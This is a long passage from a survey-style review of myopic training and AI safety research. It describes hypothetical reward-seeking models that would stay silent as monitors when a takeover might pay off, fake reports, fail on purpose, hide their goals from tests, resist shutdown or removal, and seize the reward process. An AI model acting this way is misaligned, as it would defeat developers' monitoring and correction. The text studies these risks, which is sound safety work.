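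Retroactive reward works only on an agent that cares about the final reward for its current episode, however late someone enters it. An episode can last only a few steps while its reward stays open to revision for years. Developers would encourage agents to care about these revisions if they regularly corrected rewards after discovering cheating late. Simulation works even on an agent with a discount factor of 0, because the reward arrives immediately inside the simulation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised a similar possibility, in which a myopic system believes that a future AI is simulating it to make it work towards a takeover.

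How likely a takeover must seem before an agent stays silent about an attack depends on how much reward it gives up by doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is monitoring another copy of itself. Reporting an attack earns 0.9 and staying silent earns 0.5, but after a successful takeover the winner will change the reward for reporting to 0 and the reward for silence to 1. Silence is the better choice if the monitor puts the chance of a takeover above about 29%. If the attack is so subtle that silence would earn 0.89 without a takeover, a chance of about 1% is enough. The same thresholds apply to the chance that the monitor is in a simulation run by the winner. If rewards have no upper limit and the winner offers 1,000 for silence, a chance of about 1 in 2,500 is enough even in the first case.

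There are several reasons to take the danger seriously. The incentives are easy to provide, and a system could work this out on its own. They would also be most noticeable when the stakes are highest, because many parties would then want to influence the system's decision. Some reward-seekers may act as though they are in training no matter how strong the evidence that they aren't. If such a system knew that its developers had stopped training it, it might conclude that any remaining reward must come from somebody else.

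However, training has only ever reinforced actions for fairly immediate results, so many fitness-seekers may not care what happens years later. The winner of a takeover might also fail to reward its helpers. This problem is known as Parfit's hitchhiker, after a stranded traveller who gets a lift by promising to pay on arrival, but has no reason to pay once in town. In theory, reinforcement learning should produce agents that wouldn't pay in the traveller's position. Redwood Research takes little comfort from this, because if giving the reward takes almost no resources, even a slight regard for past helpers would be enough. Finally, if every copy gets the full reward after a takeover whether or not it helped, each would prefer to free-ride and let the others risk getting caught.

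The system's behavior also depends on who it expects to reward it in the future. Developers who stay in control can reward past loyalty as easily as a usurper can reward past treachery. Suspecting that it is in a simulation could also make the system behave better, because developers regularly test models in invented high-stakes situations and so are the obvious candidates to be running the simulation.

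All this assumes that models care about whoever hands out their rewards, and the evidence on that is mixed. The o3 results from Højmark and colleagues support it. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce them with Olmo 3 and did not find the same effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Developers have some possible defences. They could delete the records of what a monitor did, so that nobody could later retrain it on that episode, though someone could still simulate it. They could train copies of a model in identical-looking situations, each with rewards designed by different people, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own rewards. They could also give the system most of what it wants for as long as it appears to cooperate, so that a usurper could offer it little more. Redwood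 Research also considers making a system overconfident that its developers will stay in charge, but recommends this mainly for monitors, because the false belief could make the system's strategic advice worse.

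## Theory: which goals short-horizon training selects

Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, by choosing what to reward, and training produces a system that earns the reward. If they reward one action at a time, the system may learn a goal that concerns only its current action. It may instead learn a goal about something years away, as long as that goal leads it to take the same well-rewarded actions.

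### Acting on an overseer's approval

Much of the thinking about myopic training goes back to Christiano's approval-directed agents, which leave long-term planning to an overseer. In Christiano's example, the agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if they considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur could drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead give 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to a detour and 0 to a crossing where the bridge collapses. Arthur then takes the detour, because crossing still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

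Arthur takes only actions that look good to Hugh, so he won't carry out a brilliant plan that Hugh cannot follow. Christiano accepts this limit because mistakes would be less dangerous. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too, and Hugh can see this and correct it, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake. Christiano would strengthen the overseer as the agent becomes more capable.

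The proposal describes how an agent decides but not how to train one. The obvious method is to use the overseer's approval as the reward for each action, with a discount factor of 0. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that this method would make training much harder and that nobody had shown it to be safer. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the method.

### Ngo and Shah on who judges the consequences

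Ngo objected that under myopic training the supervisor has to predict what each action will lead to. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can give it 0 at first and a reward later, when the reply shows whether the email was any good. The later reward counts towards the email's return, so training can reinforce sending it. With a discount factor of 0, the later reward doesn't count towards that return, so the supervisor has to judge the email before anyone has replied.

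Ngo thinks having a supervisor rate every action would be a severe burden for difficult tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, could learn from whether it won, which a few lines of code can check. A supervisor who had to rate every move would have needed to understand Go at AlphaGo's level before AlphaGo did. Ngo thinks this requirement would have delayed the project by years or decades.

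Shah replied that someone has to predict outcomes anyway, since nobody can wait a hundred years to see how an action turned out. Leaving the predictions to the agent means trusting it to judge outcomes as people would, so Shah would rather leave them to a human with AI assistance. In a method called debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and the judge and one debater can supervise the other. Such an overseer can know more than the system it trains, but developers still need that system because the overseer is too slow and expensive to do all the work.

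Shah also pointed out that the supervisor could wait for the reply before rating the email. Most reinforcement learning algorithms do not use rewards until a trajectory, the full run of actions, has ended. Ngo calls delaying the rating in this way "semi-myopia". Training still reinforces each action only by its own rating, but the rating reflects what actually happened. Ngo agreed that semi-myopia would make supervision easier, but thought it would make manipulation easier too.

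Another of Ngo's objections is that approval is a judgement of outcomes in disguise. A supervisor who approves of actions for their long-run results is estimating what reinforcement learning calls a Q-function: the return from taking an action now and the best possible actions afterwards. In fact, any approval function is the Q-function of some ordinary reward function:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

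M(s, a) is the approval for action a in situation s, and R is the equivalent reward. The last term is the highest approval available in the next situation, s′, multiplied by the discount factor, γ. Suppose sending the email gets an approval of 0.8, the best action after it gets 0.7, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward for sending the email is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.17. A far-sighted agent adds the 0.63 still to come and gets 0.8 again. Both kinds of training therefore favour the same actions, and if finding those actions requires long-range planning, both favour systems that plan.

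Shah accepted the equivalence but argued that the mistakes people make with approval are less dangerous than those they make with reward. In one experiment, an agent rewarded with points in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A human rating each action would not have approved of the circling. Shah argued more generally that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic strategy the best one, because most simple rewards give an agent a reason to gain power, and that a small error in approval is unlikely to have this effect. Another participant added that Ngo's equivalence proves too much, because even random approval scores are equivalent to some reward function, but an agent that followed them would not seek power.

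Ngo answered with the example of a berry-picking agent. If the supervisor approves of whatever seems likely to bring in more berries, the agent learns to acquire resources and influence, just as it would if it earned a reward for each berry. Shah said the supervisor would disapprove when they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo replied that a supervisor who can see this could penalise it just as well in ordinary reinforcement learning.

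Much of the disagreement is about whether people can judge an action by something other than its expected results. Shah thinks they do so constantly. Most people reject killing one person to give his organs to five others, and they don't reach that view by adding up consequences. Ngo thinks that people naturally judge by outcomes, and that supervising an agent capable of new strategies would require them to. Shah's point is convincing for actions that people recognise as wrong on sight, but it helps little with a move like AlphaGo's, whose merit appears only later in the game.

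Ngo argues that short-horizon training can still reinforce manipulative plans, because a supervisor has to predict where a plan leads in order to rate its first step. Suppose developers train a model to write bestselling novels but rate one paragraph at a time, so that it cannot manipulate the supervisor over a whole book. The model plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda and writes the opening paragraph. To rate that paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and an accurate prediction includes the propaganda. The predicted propaganda sways the supervisor to rate the opening slightly higher, so training reinforces the plan to manipulate.

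The supervisor could perhaps predict that there will be propaganda without predicting what it will say. But Ngo argues that the supervisor then couldn't tell whether the book would sell because of the propaganda. Ngo also doesn't expect vague predictions to be good enough for other work. When an agent that builds rockets makes a particular bolt, its supervisor has to know that the rocket will need it months later. A supervisor who can foresee such details can probably foresee the propaganda too. Ngo admits that predictions might be precise enough for rockets and too vague for propaganda, but considers this unlikely.

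Semi-myopia exposes the supervisor to the propaganda. A supervisor who reads the whole book before rating any of it may be persuaded by the ending and give higher ratings to every paragraph that led up to it. Shah proposes stopping the trajectory before the agent has taken enough actions to manipulate anyone, but this brings back the problem of judging early.

Myopic training makes more difference to tampering with the reward signal. If an agent could overwrite its reward at certain steps, ordinary training would teach it to work towards reaching those steps, while myopic training would teach it only to overwrite the reward when it happened to be at one. Ngo doubts that this matters much in practice, because an agent is very unlikely to discover such tampering by accident, so one that tampers probably already wanted to.

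Hubinger identified an exception to Ngo's argument about manipulation. In imitative amplification, the model only has to match the overseer's answer, so nobody has to judge the consequences of the model's answer. Ngo accepted this in principle but doubted that imitation could compete with other training methods.

Ngo and Shah agree that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. Shah defends myopic training because its errors should be milder, and does not consider myopic cognition a major benefit. Ngo would add some myopic supervision to mostly non-myopic training.

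### Goals that outlast the episode

A system can think about the distant future to win approval without caring about that future. Knowing how far ahead training pushes it to look helps explain how training might make it care. In *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023), Carlsmith notes that people tend to call any natural unit an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot, but he defines an episode as the period after an action within which training penalises a system for ignoring the action's results. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period cannot exceed six months, because no update could have depended on anything later.

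Training can select for results over a period longer than a single game or prediction. Carlsmith imagines developers who create 1,000 agents, have each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, and keep the agent that does best in the last game. Even if training rewards each game separately, this selection favors an agent that sacrifices early games to do better in the last one. Language models are a less obvious example. They predict one fragment of text at a time, but training also strengthens calculations that help predict later fragments.

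Training puts no direct pressure on a system to care about results after the period its reward covers. It also penalises a long-term goal whenever that goal reduces present reward. Carlsmith, in *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* (2023), gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If the model cares only that somebody eventually solves it, it might spend the five minutes writing a letter asking future generations to do so. It would get a low score, and training would make such letters less likely.

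But a long-term goal can survive training if it rarely interferes with earning reward. Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limit by default. A model that learns the goal of solving its problem has no reason to stop pursuing it when the five minutes are up. Similarly, a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins might learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. If it doesn't know that later episodes exist, it behaves exactly like a model whose goal covers only the current episode. Later it may understand how training works and conclude that it will get more coins in the long run if it does what its trainers want for now.

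Developers can weaken a model's long-term goal if they act early. They could offer the model one coin now or ten after the episode, and penalise it for waiting. If the model has a long-term goal but doesn't yet understand training, it will choose the ten, and the penalties will weaken that goal. Once it understands training, it may take the one coin to hide its goal. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about removing long-term goals that appear before a model understands training.

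Training might also create a long-term goal because the goal makes a model cooperate with training. For example, a model might want to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, which sometimes lowers its reward. If its curiosity extended into the distant future, it might do whatever training rewards in order to survive and explore later, which would raise its reward. But gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights, works in small steps, so it can find this change only if each step also raises reward. Extending the curiosity from one hour to two does not raise reward if the trainers can still modify the model throughout those two hours.

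Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. A tiny adjustment to his brain seems unlikely to make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith does not rule out that many small adjustments could, because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can add up to. Some people, for example, argued that eyes could not evolve. A weak long-term drive might also arise by chance and then grow, because each increase brings a little more reward.

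Longer episodes increase the danger because they give a reward-seeker more time to benefit from a seizure of the reward process. If episodes last a month, it has a reason to support any seizure that would increase its reward within that month. Longer episodes may also make beyond-episode goals more likely, but this is less certain. Training cannot directly penalise a model for neglecting the year five trillion, whether episodes last five minutes or a month. But a model trained on month-long episodes is more used to thinking about distant results, and Carlsmith guesses that this makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely.

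Short episodes can also teach long-term goals if the rewards depend on long-term predictions. Training a model on thousands of year-long attempts to increase a company's annual profit would take too long. Developers could instead reward each short piece of work according to how much profit they expect from it. Carlsmith notes that this might make the model care about the profit itself, a beyond-episode goal that the developers created on purpose. It might also make the model care only about their assessments. The developers cannot see the later results, so they may fail to distinguish a model that wants honest profits from one that would do great harm to get them. Ngo's argument that approval implicitly involves a judgement of outcomes therefore applies to goals as well as actions, since the supervisor can consider outcomes long after the episode ends.

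### Rewards that developers revise

Developers who want more accurate feedback might give a model their best guess at a reward immediately and revise it as they learn more. This doesn't slow training, and it teaches the model to consider consequences that take weeks to appear. But an action's final reward then depends on everything that happens up to the last revision. *Scheming AIs* warns that such revisions can inadvertently extend the episode. A model might come to want the reward recorded in the developers' database to stay high permanently, which would give it a reason to gain and keep power.

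Revisions can also select for longer planning horizons. Suppose 95 of 100 versions of a coding model optimise only for their score an hour after finishing, while the other 5 optimise for looking good indefinitely. If they can fake user reports, the 95 do so and the 5 do not, because somebody might find out later. When the developers discover the fake reports and penalise the versions responsible, they favour the 5. The developers wanted a model that does not fake reports, but the penalty also favours any model that fakes them only when nobody will ever notice.

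Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), an essay by Ajeya Cotra, takes this argument to its conclusion. Developers can penalise every failed attempt to escape their control, but they cannot penalise a takeover that leaves them unable to change the rewards. Cotra considers several things such a model might care about:

- If it cares about the stored number, it could seize the datacentre.
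- If it cares about what certain people enter, it could coerce them.
- If it cares about whether people believe it is doing well, it could control what they see.

Cotra expects a sufficiently powerful system to do better by taking control in most such cases.

The argument is weaker for models that don't care about their reward. A model that wants to avoid hurting people has no particular reason to care what reward developers later record. A late correction might also teach it the intended lesson, for example that faking reports is wrong. Developers can't tell from training alone which lesson a model has learned, because an honest model and one willing to wait for reward behave alike wherever developers eventually check.

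### What different fitness-seekers would do

In 2026 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued that reward is only one of several aims that training might favour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* places possible aims in a causal diagram. Actions lead to reward, and reward leads training to strengthen whatever produced the actions, giving it influence over what the model does in deployment. A fitness-seeker aims at something on this path, causally close to being selected. A schemer aims at something further along, such as paperclips in the distant future, and wants influence only as a means to it.

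Both kinds of aim could do well in training, but a schemer has to keep working out that good performance serves its distant goal. If it always concludes that it should perform well, this reasoning never changes its behavior, and Mallen suggests that the reasoning might fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. A model could also perform well through a collection of habits, without aiming at selection or anything near it. *Reward is not the optimization target* counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without pizza to pizza without reward. A model that learned to go to the pizza because going there earned reward could fail this test while scoring perfectly in training.

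Suppose developers credibly offer a model high reward for openly misbehaving. Three kinds of fitness-seeker would respond as follows:

| What it wants | What it does with the offer | When it might seize power |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the episode | Accepts, which reveals the problem | If it can succeed within the episode |
| High return on the current action | Accepts, if the reward counts towards that action | Only with the help of other actions |
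| Influence in deployment | Refuses, to avoid removal | Once nobody could remove it afterwards |

In an honest test, developers make a model a genuine offer that gives it a reason to reveal its goal. For example, they could give it real control over its training process inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. If the model wants reward on the episode, setting it to the maximum is its best strategy. It is hard to convince the model of this, since it may suspect that developers will interrupt the test and train against what it does. Schemers are harder to test, because developers don't know what to offer them and a schemer may expect to gain more by waiting.

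A developer who knows that a model wants reward on the episode can use reward to get it to show its abilities. For example, the task might be to hack a computer so that a blue banana appears on its screen. Success is easy to check, so a reward-seeker has no reason to hide its ability, whereas a schemer might fail on purpose. This approach is harder to use when results take longer to check. A 2026 post by Mallen proposes getting long-term forecasts from short-sighted fitness-seekers through a chain of short-term ones. In a simple version, developers would score each weekly forecast of next year's profits against the following week's forecast, and only the last against the actual profits. Each forecast would be only as reliable as the later ones used to score it, and a model that could manipulate those later forecasts would have a reason to do so.

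A model that seeks return on the action is more selfish, but the actions in an episode need not conflict. With a constant discount factor, the return for one action is the next reward plus γ times the return for the following action:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

At each step, the system therefore gains when the next action does well, so it has little reason to resist handing over control. Conflict arises when developers reward steps by different standards. MONA, for example, adds a separate approval reward to each step, which can favour return-on-the-action seekers. Redwood Research considers such systems potentially safer than seekers of reward on the episode, because taking over the world in a single action is close to impossible. It has limited confidence in this, since the system might still find a way to cooperate across steps.

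Quirks of the training algorithm can also favour one aim over another. Many algorithms limit how much a single update can strengthen an action. Suppose, to simplify, that any return above 1 strengthens an action only as much as a return of 1 does. A safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 10 one time in five and otherwise 0. The gamble's average return is 2, twice that of the safe action, but on average it is strengthened only a fifth as much. A system that aims to maximise return will gamble, so training comes to favour a system that aims directly at being strengthened and therefore takes the safe action.

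A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the model doing the work after training, even if this means giving up reward now. Unlike a typical schemer, it need not want power for decades. But once it is deployed and has little more to gain in the short term, even a slight interest in keeping its influence for longer could guide its behavior. If it became able to take control confidently, it could make sure nobody ever removed it.

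### Selecting against the ones that get caught

Developers are likely to notice a reward-seeker before it becomes dangerous. It may fail an honest test, or cheat so openly to rescue a failing episode that somebody sees it. Developers can also keep some careful checks out of training and compare the results with the rewards the model earned. But after noticing the problem, they will still want a model they can use. If they train until the warning signs disappear, they may end up with a reward-seeker that no longer believes honest tests, or with an influence-seeker or schemer that passes the tests in order to remain in use.

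A model could switch from seeking reward to protecting its place without an elaborate new goal. Suppose it has survived training by earning high reward, and now faces a test in which high reward will get it removed. It might treat the offered reward as a loophole and act to avoid removal instead. Redwood Research suggests that training may produce an aim of being selected, by whatever means, as naturally as an aim of getting reward.

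Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that keeps finding misalignment may lose the race unless it deploys the model anyway or trains against the signs. Keeping the tests out of training is not enough, because other changes to training could teach the model to recognise tests or avoid notice in general. Better incentives might prevent the problem from arising. In one method, inoculation prompting, developers tell a model to exploit flawed rewards during training, so that exploiting them is compatible with following instructions. Redwood Research considers this promising but doesn't expect it to work perfectly. It would also train the model without such instructions on some tasks where developers are confident in their oversight.

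These predictions concern idealised systems. Real models probably have mixed motives, and even a slight interest in long-term power could lead a mostly short-sighted model to undermine its developers when doing so barely reduces its reward.

### How long an episode seems to the system

The danger from a reward-seeker depends on how long it thinks its episode will last. If nobody could take over within six months, a system that expects its episode to end sooner has no reason to help prepare a takeover. *Scheming AIs* adds that it would have a reason to report other systems' preparations if reporting earned it reward on the episode. But a model may not learn to think in calendar time.

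In training, a model might learn that it has 100 clicks, or a certain number of words, to finish a task. A hundred clicks can take a minute, or a week if users are slow to reply. Developers may also pause training and resume it later, or run a simulated world faster than the real one. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch between steps and clock time makes goals more likely to extend beyond the episode, since a goal limited to a number of clicks has no fixed end date.

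If developers stop training a model once it is deployed, there may be no reward for it to seek. It could still act as though it were in training and try to guess which episode it is in. A single conversation would be a natural guess, but an episode can span several conversations. The model might even treat its whole deployment as one episode, which could leave enough time for a takeover.

Developers can influence a model's guess about when its episode ends through the tasks they set. Redwood Research compares asking a model to advance the frontier of AI with asking it to make one part of training more efficient on a small budget. The smaller task gives a reward-seeker less time and less reason to undermine its developers. But when a large project is divided this way, models that care only about their own parts may cooperate badly. Dividing the project also works only if the reward is final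 when each task ends. A model that knows its developers revise rewards months later has good reason to think its episode continues after the task.

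## Theory: whether a system without steady long-run goals can be aligned

Training may leave a system with only short-term aims, or with aims that change from one input to the next. Such a system seems unlikely to plot a takeover, but it may still fail to do what people want. Researchers disagree about whether it would develop steady long-run goals as it became more capable, whether developers could correct it, and how much useful work it could do.

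### Whether incoherence lasts

One reason to expect a system's aims to settle down is that inconsistent preferences can leave it worse off. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. About to get a slice of mushroom, this person pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept a free swap of pineapple for onion, and another of onion for mushroom, which leaves them with the original slice and a penny poorer. Anyone who repeats the offers can collect another penny each time, so philosophers call this a money pump.

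Yudkowsky calls the pizza eater's strategy dominated, because refusing every offer would have left them better off. The essay presents the example as one of a large family of "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that avoids dominated strategies must behave as though it maximises expected utility. This means giving each outcome a numerical value and choosing the action with the highest average value. If so, a system with conflicting aims might be only a stage on the way to a more capable system with consistent ones.

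The pizza eater loses the penny partly through short-sightedness. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines "myopic choice" as judging each choice as if it were the only one the agent would ever make. An eater who knew about all three offers could reason backwards from the last. They would trade onion for mushroom, so taking the onion would only lead back to mushroom. They would therefore stop at pineapple, having paid a penny for a slice they prefer to mushroom.

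Gustafsson shows that foresight alone does not protect an agent with circular preferences, because the money pump works again if the payment comes first. Suppose the pizza eater has an onion slice and can pay a penny to keep it, which ends the offers. If they refuse, they can swap it for pineapple, and if they refuse that too, they can swap it for mushroom. They know they would accept mushroom at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and they would take pineapple. The first offer is then a choice between pineapple and keeping the onion slice for a penny. They pay the penny, though they could have kept the slice for nothing by refusing every offer.

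*A confusion about preference orderings* points out that the money pump works only if the agent's past trades don't affect what it wants now. For example, someone who dislikes going back to a topping they have just given up would stop trading.

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) makes the more basic objection that none of the theorems usually cited shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, gives four conditions on preferences that are together equivalent to maximising expected utility. It does not cover what happens to agents that break them. Some other results concern agents that accept a sure loss, but they restrict only what an agent believes, or they assume some of the four conditions.

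Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a "preferential gap", and no single scale of value describes their preferences.

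Such a person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. If they know the offers in advance and their preferences are not circular, the policy never makes them act against a preference. It also protects them from every money pump that exploits a gap. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they do not apply to this person either.

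Thornley's argument allows for capable agents that do not maximise a utility function, but it does not cover the pizza eater, whose preferences are circular. The policy also requires an agent to remember the options it has turned down, which a system that starts each conversation afresh cannot do.

One commenter replied that Yudkowsky made a looser claim than Thornley supposes, namely that for each kind of self-defeating behaviour an agent avoids, observers can credit it with a matching kind of consistency. Another doubted that anyone could money-pump a superintelligence. An agent with inconsistent preferences might lose money in financial markets, but it could learn to be careful there without making the rest of its preferences consistent.

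Even a perfectly coherent agent need not pursue goals in any ordinary sense. The research group AI Impacts credits Rohin Shah with observing that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, since one can always write a function that ranks that exact history highest. Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah about what follows, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that these arguments still give a reason to expect pressure towards goals. Adam Bales rejects the whole argument from coherence in a paper that Harris summarises. He denies that AI will always avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, and that people could predict the behaviour of an agent that maximised it.

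The money-pump arguments therefore do not show that an incoherent system has to become coherent, though other pressures might make it so. Seth Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) suggests that memory could be one. A system that reasons about how to interpret its goals, and remembers its conclusions, is in effect changing those goals. Herd thinks that if one aim is dominant, the others would probably shift towards it. A system that starts with several competing aims is much harder to predict.

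### What there is to align

Developers can try to find a single bad goal and train it away, but a system whose aims depend on the input has no single goal to correct. They might stop it misbehaving when the instructions are in English and never discover that it still misbehaves when they are in Portuguese. Some researchers expect incoherent AI to cause accidents more often than takeovers, but an accident can also be catastrophic.

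A consistently short-sighted system is easier to correct, but it gives no weight to what happens later. A system that runs a chemical plant and optimizes only today's output has no incentive to sabotage the plant as part of a plan to gain power. But if it notices a valve that will fail next month and poison a river, it has no incentive to tell anyone, unless reporting the valve earns it something today.

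Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks a system does not have to care about people to be aligned in the technical sense. According to *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), it is enough that the system follows its instructions, and the intention behind them, in all situations, and that people can get an accurate account of its reasoning and actions. On this view, the plant's owners can supply the concern for the future by telling the system to report any fault that might eventually hurt someone. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, is similarly hopeful that instructions can rule out the worst behaviour, because sabotage or an attempted takeover would flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instructions.

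This answers the worry about indifference well, since a system can act on a concern it does not share. It answers the worry about inconsistency less well, because a system that follows instructions in all situations already has one steady aim, which an incoherent system lacks. Barak expects developers to approach full reliability gradually and compares the problem to cryptography, where a slightly longer key makes a code vastly harder to break. Nobody yet knows whether extra computing power will improve obedience at anything like that rate. Barak worries more about partial success than total failure, because a system that seems safe enough to deploy may go wrong in rare cases that people discover too late.

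Obedience can also make a system harder to correct. Herd notes that current training rewards a system for carrying out the latest instruction. A capable system told to fetch coffee might then resist being switched off or given a new task, since either would stop it from finishing. A short horizon doesn't prevent this if the shutdown would come before the coffee. Herd suggests making it more important to follow the next instruction than to complete the current one. But this gives the system a reason to avoid permanent shutdown, which would end further instructions, so Herd adds a standing order to shut down on request that ranks above both other priorities. Herd admits that this looks like a clumsy hack, though current models can already handle ranked priorities fairly well.

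Users can often trick a model into obeying requests that its developers have forbidden, and training that emphasises obedience may make this easier. A perfectly obedient system would also carry out its rightful owner's foolish or malicious orders. Barak gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose disobedience may have prevented a nuclear war, and doubts that any government would choose to deploy an AI that behaved as he did. Barak's remedies include keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions and requiring government AI to put the law above its other instructions.

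One reader of Herd's post argued that obedience will soon need more support than this. Developers already train models to refuse obviously harmful requests, but more capable models will give people far more ways to harm others than any list of forbidden actions could cover. The reader proposed that models weigh the consequences for everyone affected, which requires a good understanding of human values. Herd replied that models already understand those values quite well, but had assumed that developers would put instructions first. Despite these problems, Herd considers obedience an easier target than giving AI good values directly, and hopes that people could use an obedient AI to work out how to give AI good values.

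### Whether short-sighted systems can do useful work

Short-sighted systems will not make anyone safer if developers find them useless and build far-sighted ones instead. *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that most of AI's value will come from systems with short-term goals, meaning goals whose results people can judge on their own merits, such as designing a bridge or choosing shares to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as increasing a company's value over ten years, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out.

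People facing a hostile AI with long-term goals would have AI systems with short-term goals to help them. Barak and Edelman therefore conclude that such an AI, even a powerful one, could take over only if long-term systems were so superior in several important fields that anyone relying on short-term ones would be at a severe disadvantage.

Barak and Edelman doubt this because the world is hard to predict. An elaborate weather model easily beats a simple one a few days ahead, but its advantage disappears in longer forecasts. They expect the same of business and politics. An AI adviser could recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the directors could check the reasoning. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy nobody could explain briefly, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply. Barak and Edelman see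 little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above. If raw mental ability helped most with long-range decisions, the chief executives should have outscored the doctors.

Long horizons also make training difficult. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, it will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time but a 100-step task only about 0.6% of the time, so on the longer task it will rarely receive useful feedback. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and see no reason for this to regularly produce long-term goals. For example, a language model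 could make its own text easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over, at the cost of a few bad predictions at the start. GPT-3 did not do this because it was trained to make each prediction separately, on text that people had written. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. Developers now use it widely on language models, so the difficulty of training over long horizons is weaker evidence for their view than it was.

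The essay drew many replies. The Swedish scores were easy to criticize, because people become chief executives for many reasons besides test results. In the same data, scores also rise with company size, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest. Edelman conceded that this might be the weakest part of the essay.

Another reader objected to the comparison with weather, because weather varies within limits, whereas an agent can accumulate resources and technology for a very long time and benefit from them without predicting the future in detail. Barak answered that simple rules predict such trends about as well as complicated ones, so a brilliant planner still gains little. But a hostile AI might not need a brilliant long-term plan, and one commenter suggested that it would choose a simple one that used its strengths, such as hacking into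 as many computers as possible. Barak regards hacking as a short-term skill that defenders could use to find and repair weaknesses first.

The most detailed reply came from an alignment researcher who agreed that AI would probably be best at short, well-defined tasks, but whose main objection was that long-term goals could appear even if nobody wanted a long-term planner. Developers get better code by running it and checking the results than by judging it on paper, and experiments with MONA suggest that relying on an overseer's judgement can reduce performance. But rewarding results encourages a system to fake them, and late corrections may then favour systems that fake only what nobody will ever discover. The researcher guessed a 40% chance of serious tampering with measurements, and a 25% chance that deceptive alignment would become a serious problem that simple fixes could not solve.

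Edelman replied that deceptive alignment would have to arise extremely consistently to make short-term AI uncompetitive. If it arose only sometimes, people could use the systems without it. The researcher agreed that this would help, but said developers might not be able to tell which systems those were.

Barak proposed dividing the work among systems that each have a clear target. One would write code, another would look for bugs and a third would measure whether the new feature made a website faster. The researcher liked this idea but was unsure how far it would work, and compared it to laypeople supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good today. In real companies, people learn over many years which experts to trust. A system that gives no weight to the future has no reputation to protect, so such trust would be harder to build. Barak and Edelman make a good case that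 short-sighted systems would be valuable, but a weaker one that developers would know when they had built them.

### Far-sighted plans from short-sighted parts

Some problems seem to require planning far ahead, such as making sure that nobody ever builds a catastrophically dangerous AI. Hubinger hopes that a myopic system could help with these by imitating careful people. In the discussion of that proposal, one participant attributed to Yudkowsky something like a conservation law. If a plan succeeds in bringing about specific, distant results, then something must have reasoned about those results. If thousands of connected myopic systems produce such a plan, either some of them were not really myopic, or together they form a far-sighted reasoner as dangerous as any other. Another participant compared connecting more systems to adding gears to a perpetual motion machine, which makes the mistake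 harder to find but does not remove it.

Hubinger replied that the proposal involved no such assembly. A single myopic imitator can do the far-sighted reasoning itself without having a distant goal of its own.

The critics thought that this only moved the danger into whatever the system imitates. In their view, useful planning and deception both come from reasoning about how to get results, so a copy accurate enough to plan well would also have learned to deceive. Hubinger again answered that developers should choose something honest to imitate. One participant gave the example of Bob, a clever and well-meaning man. A copy of Bob running at a million times normal speed could do a million years of thinking in one year, and might work out how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky objected that an accurate copy would come many years too late, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would kill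 everyone.

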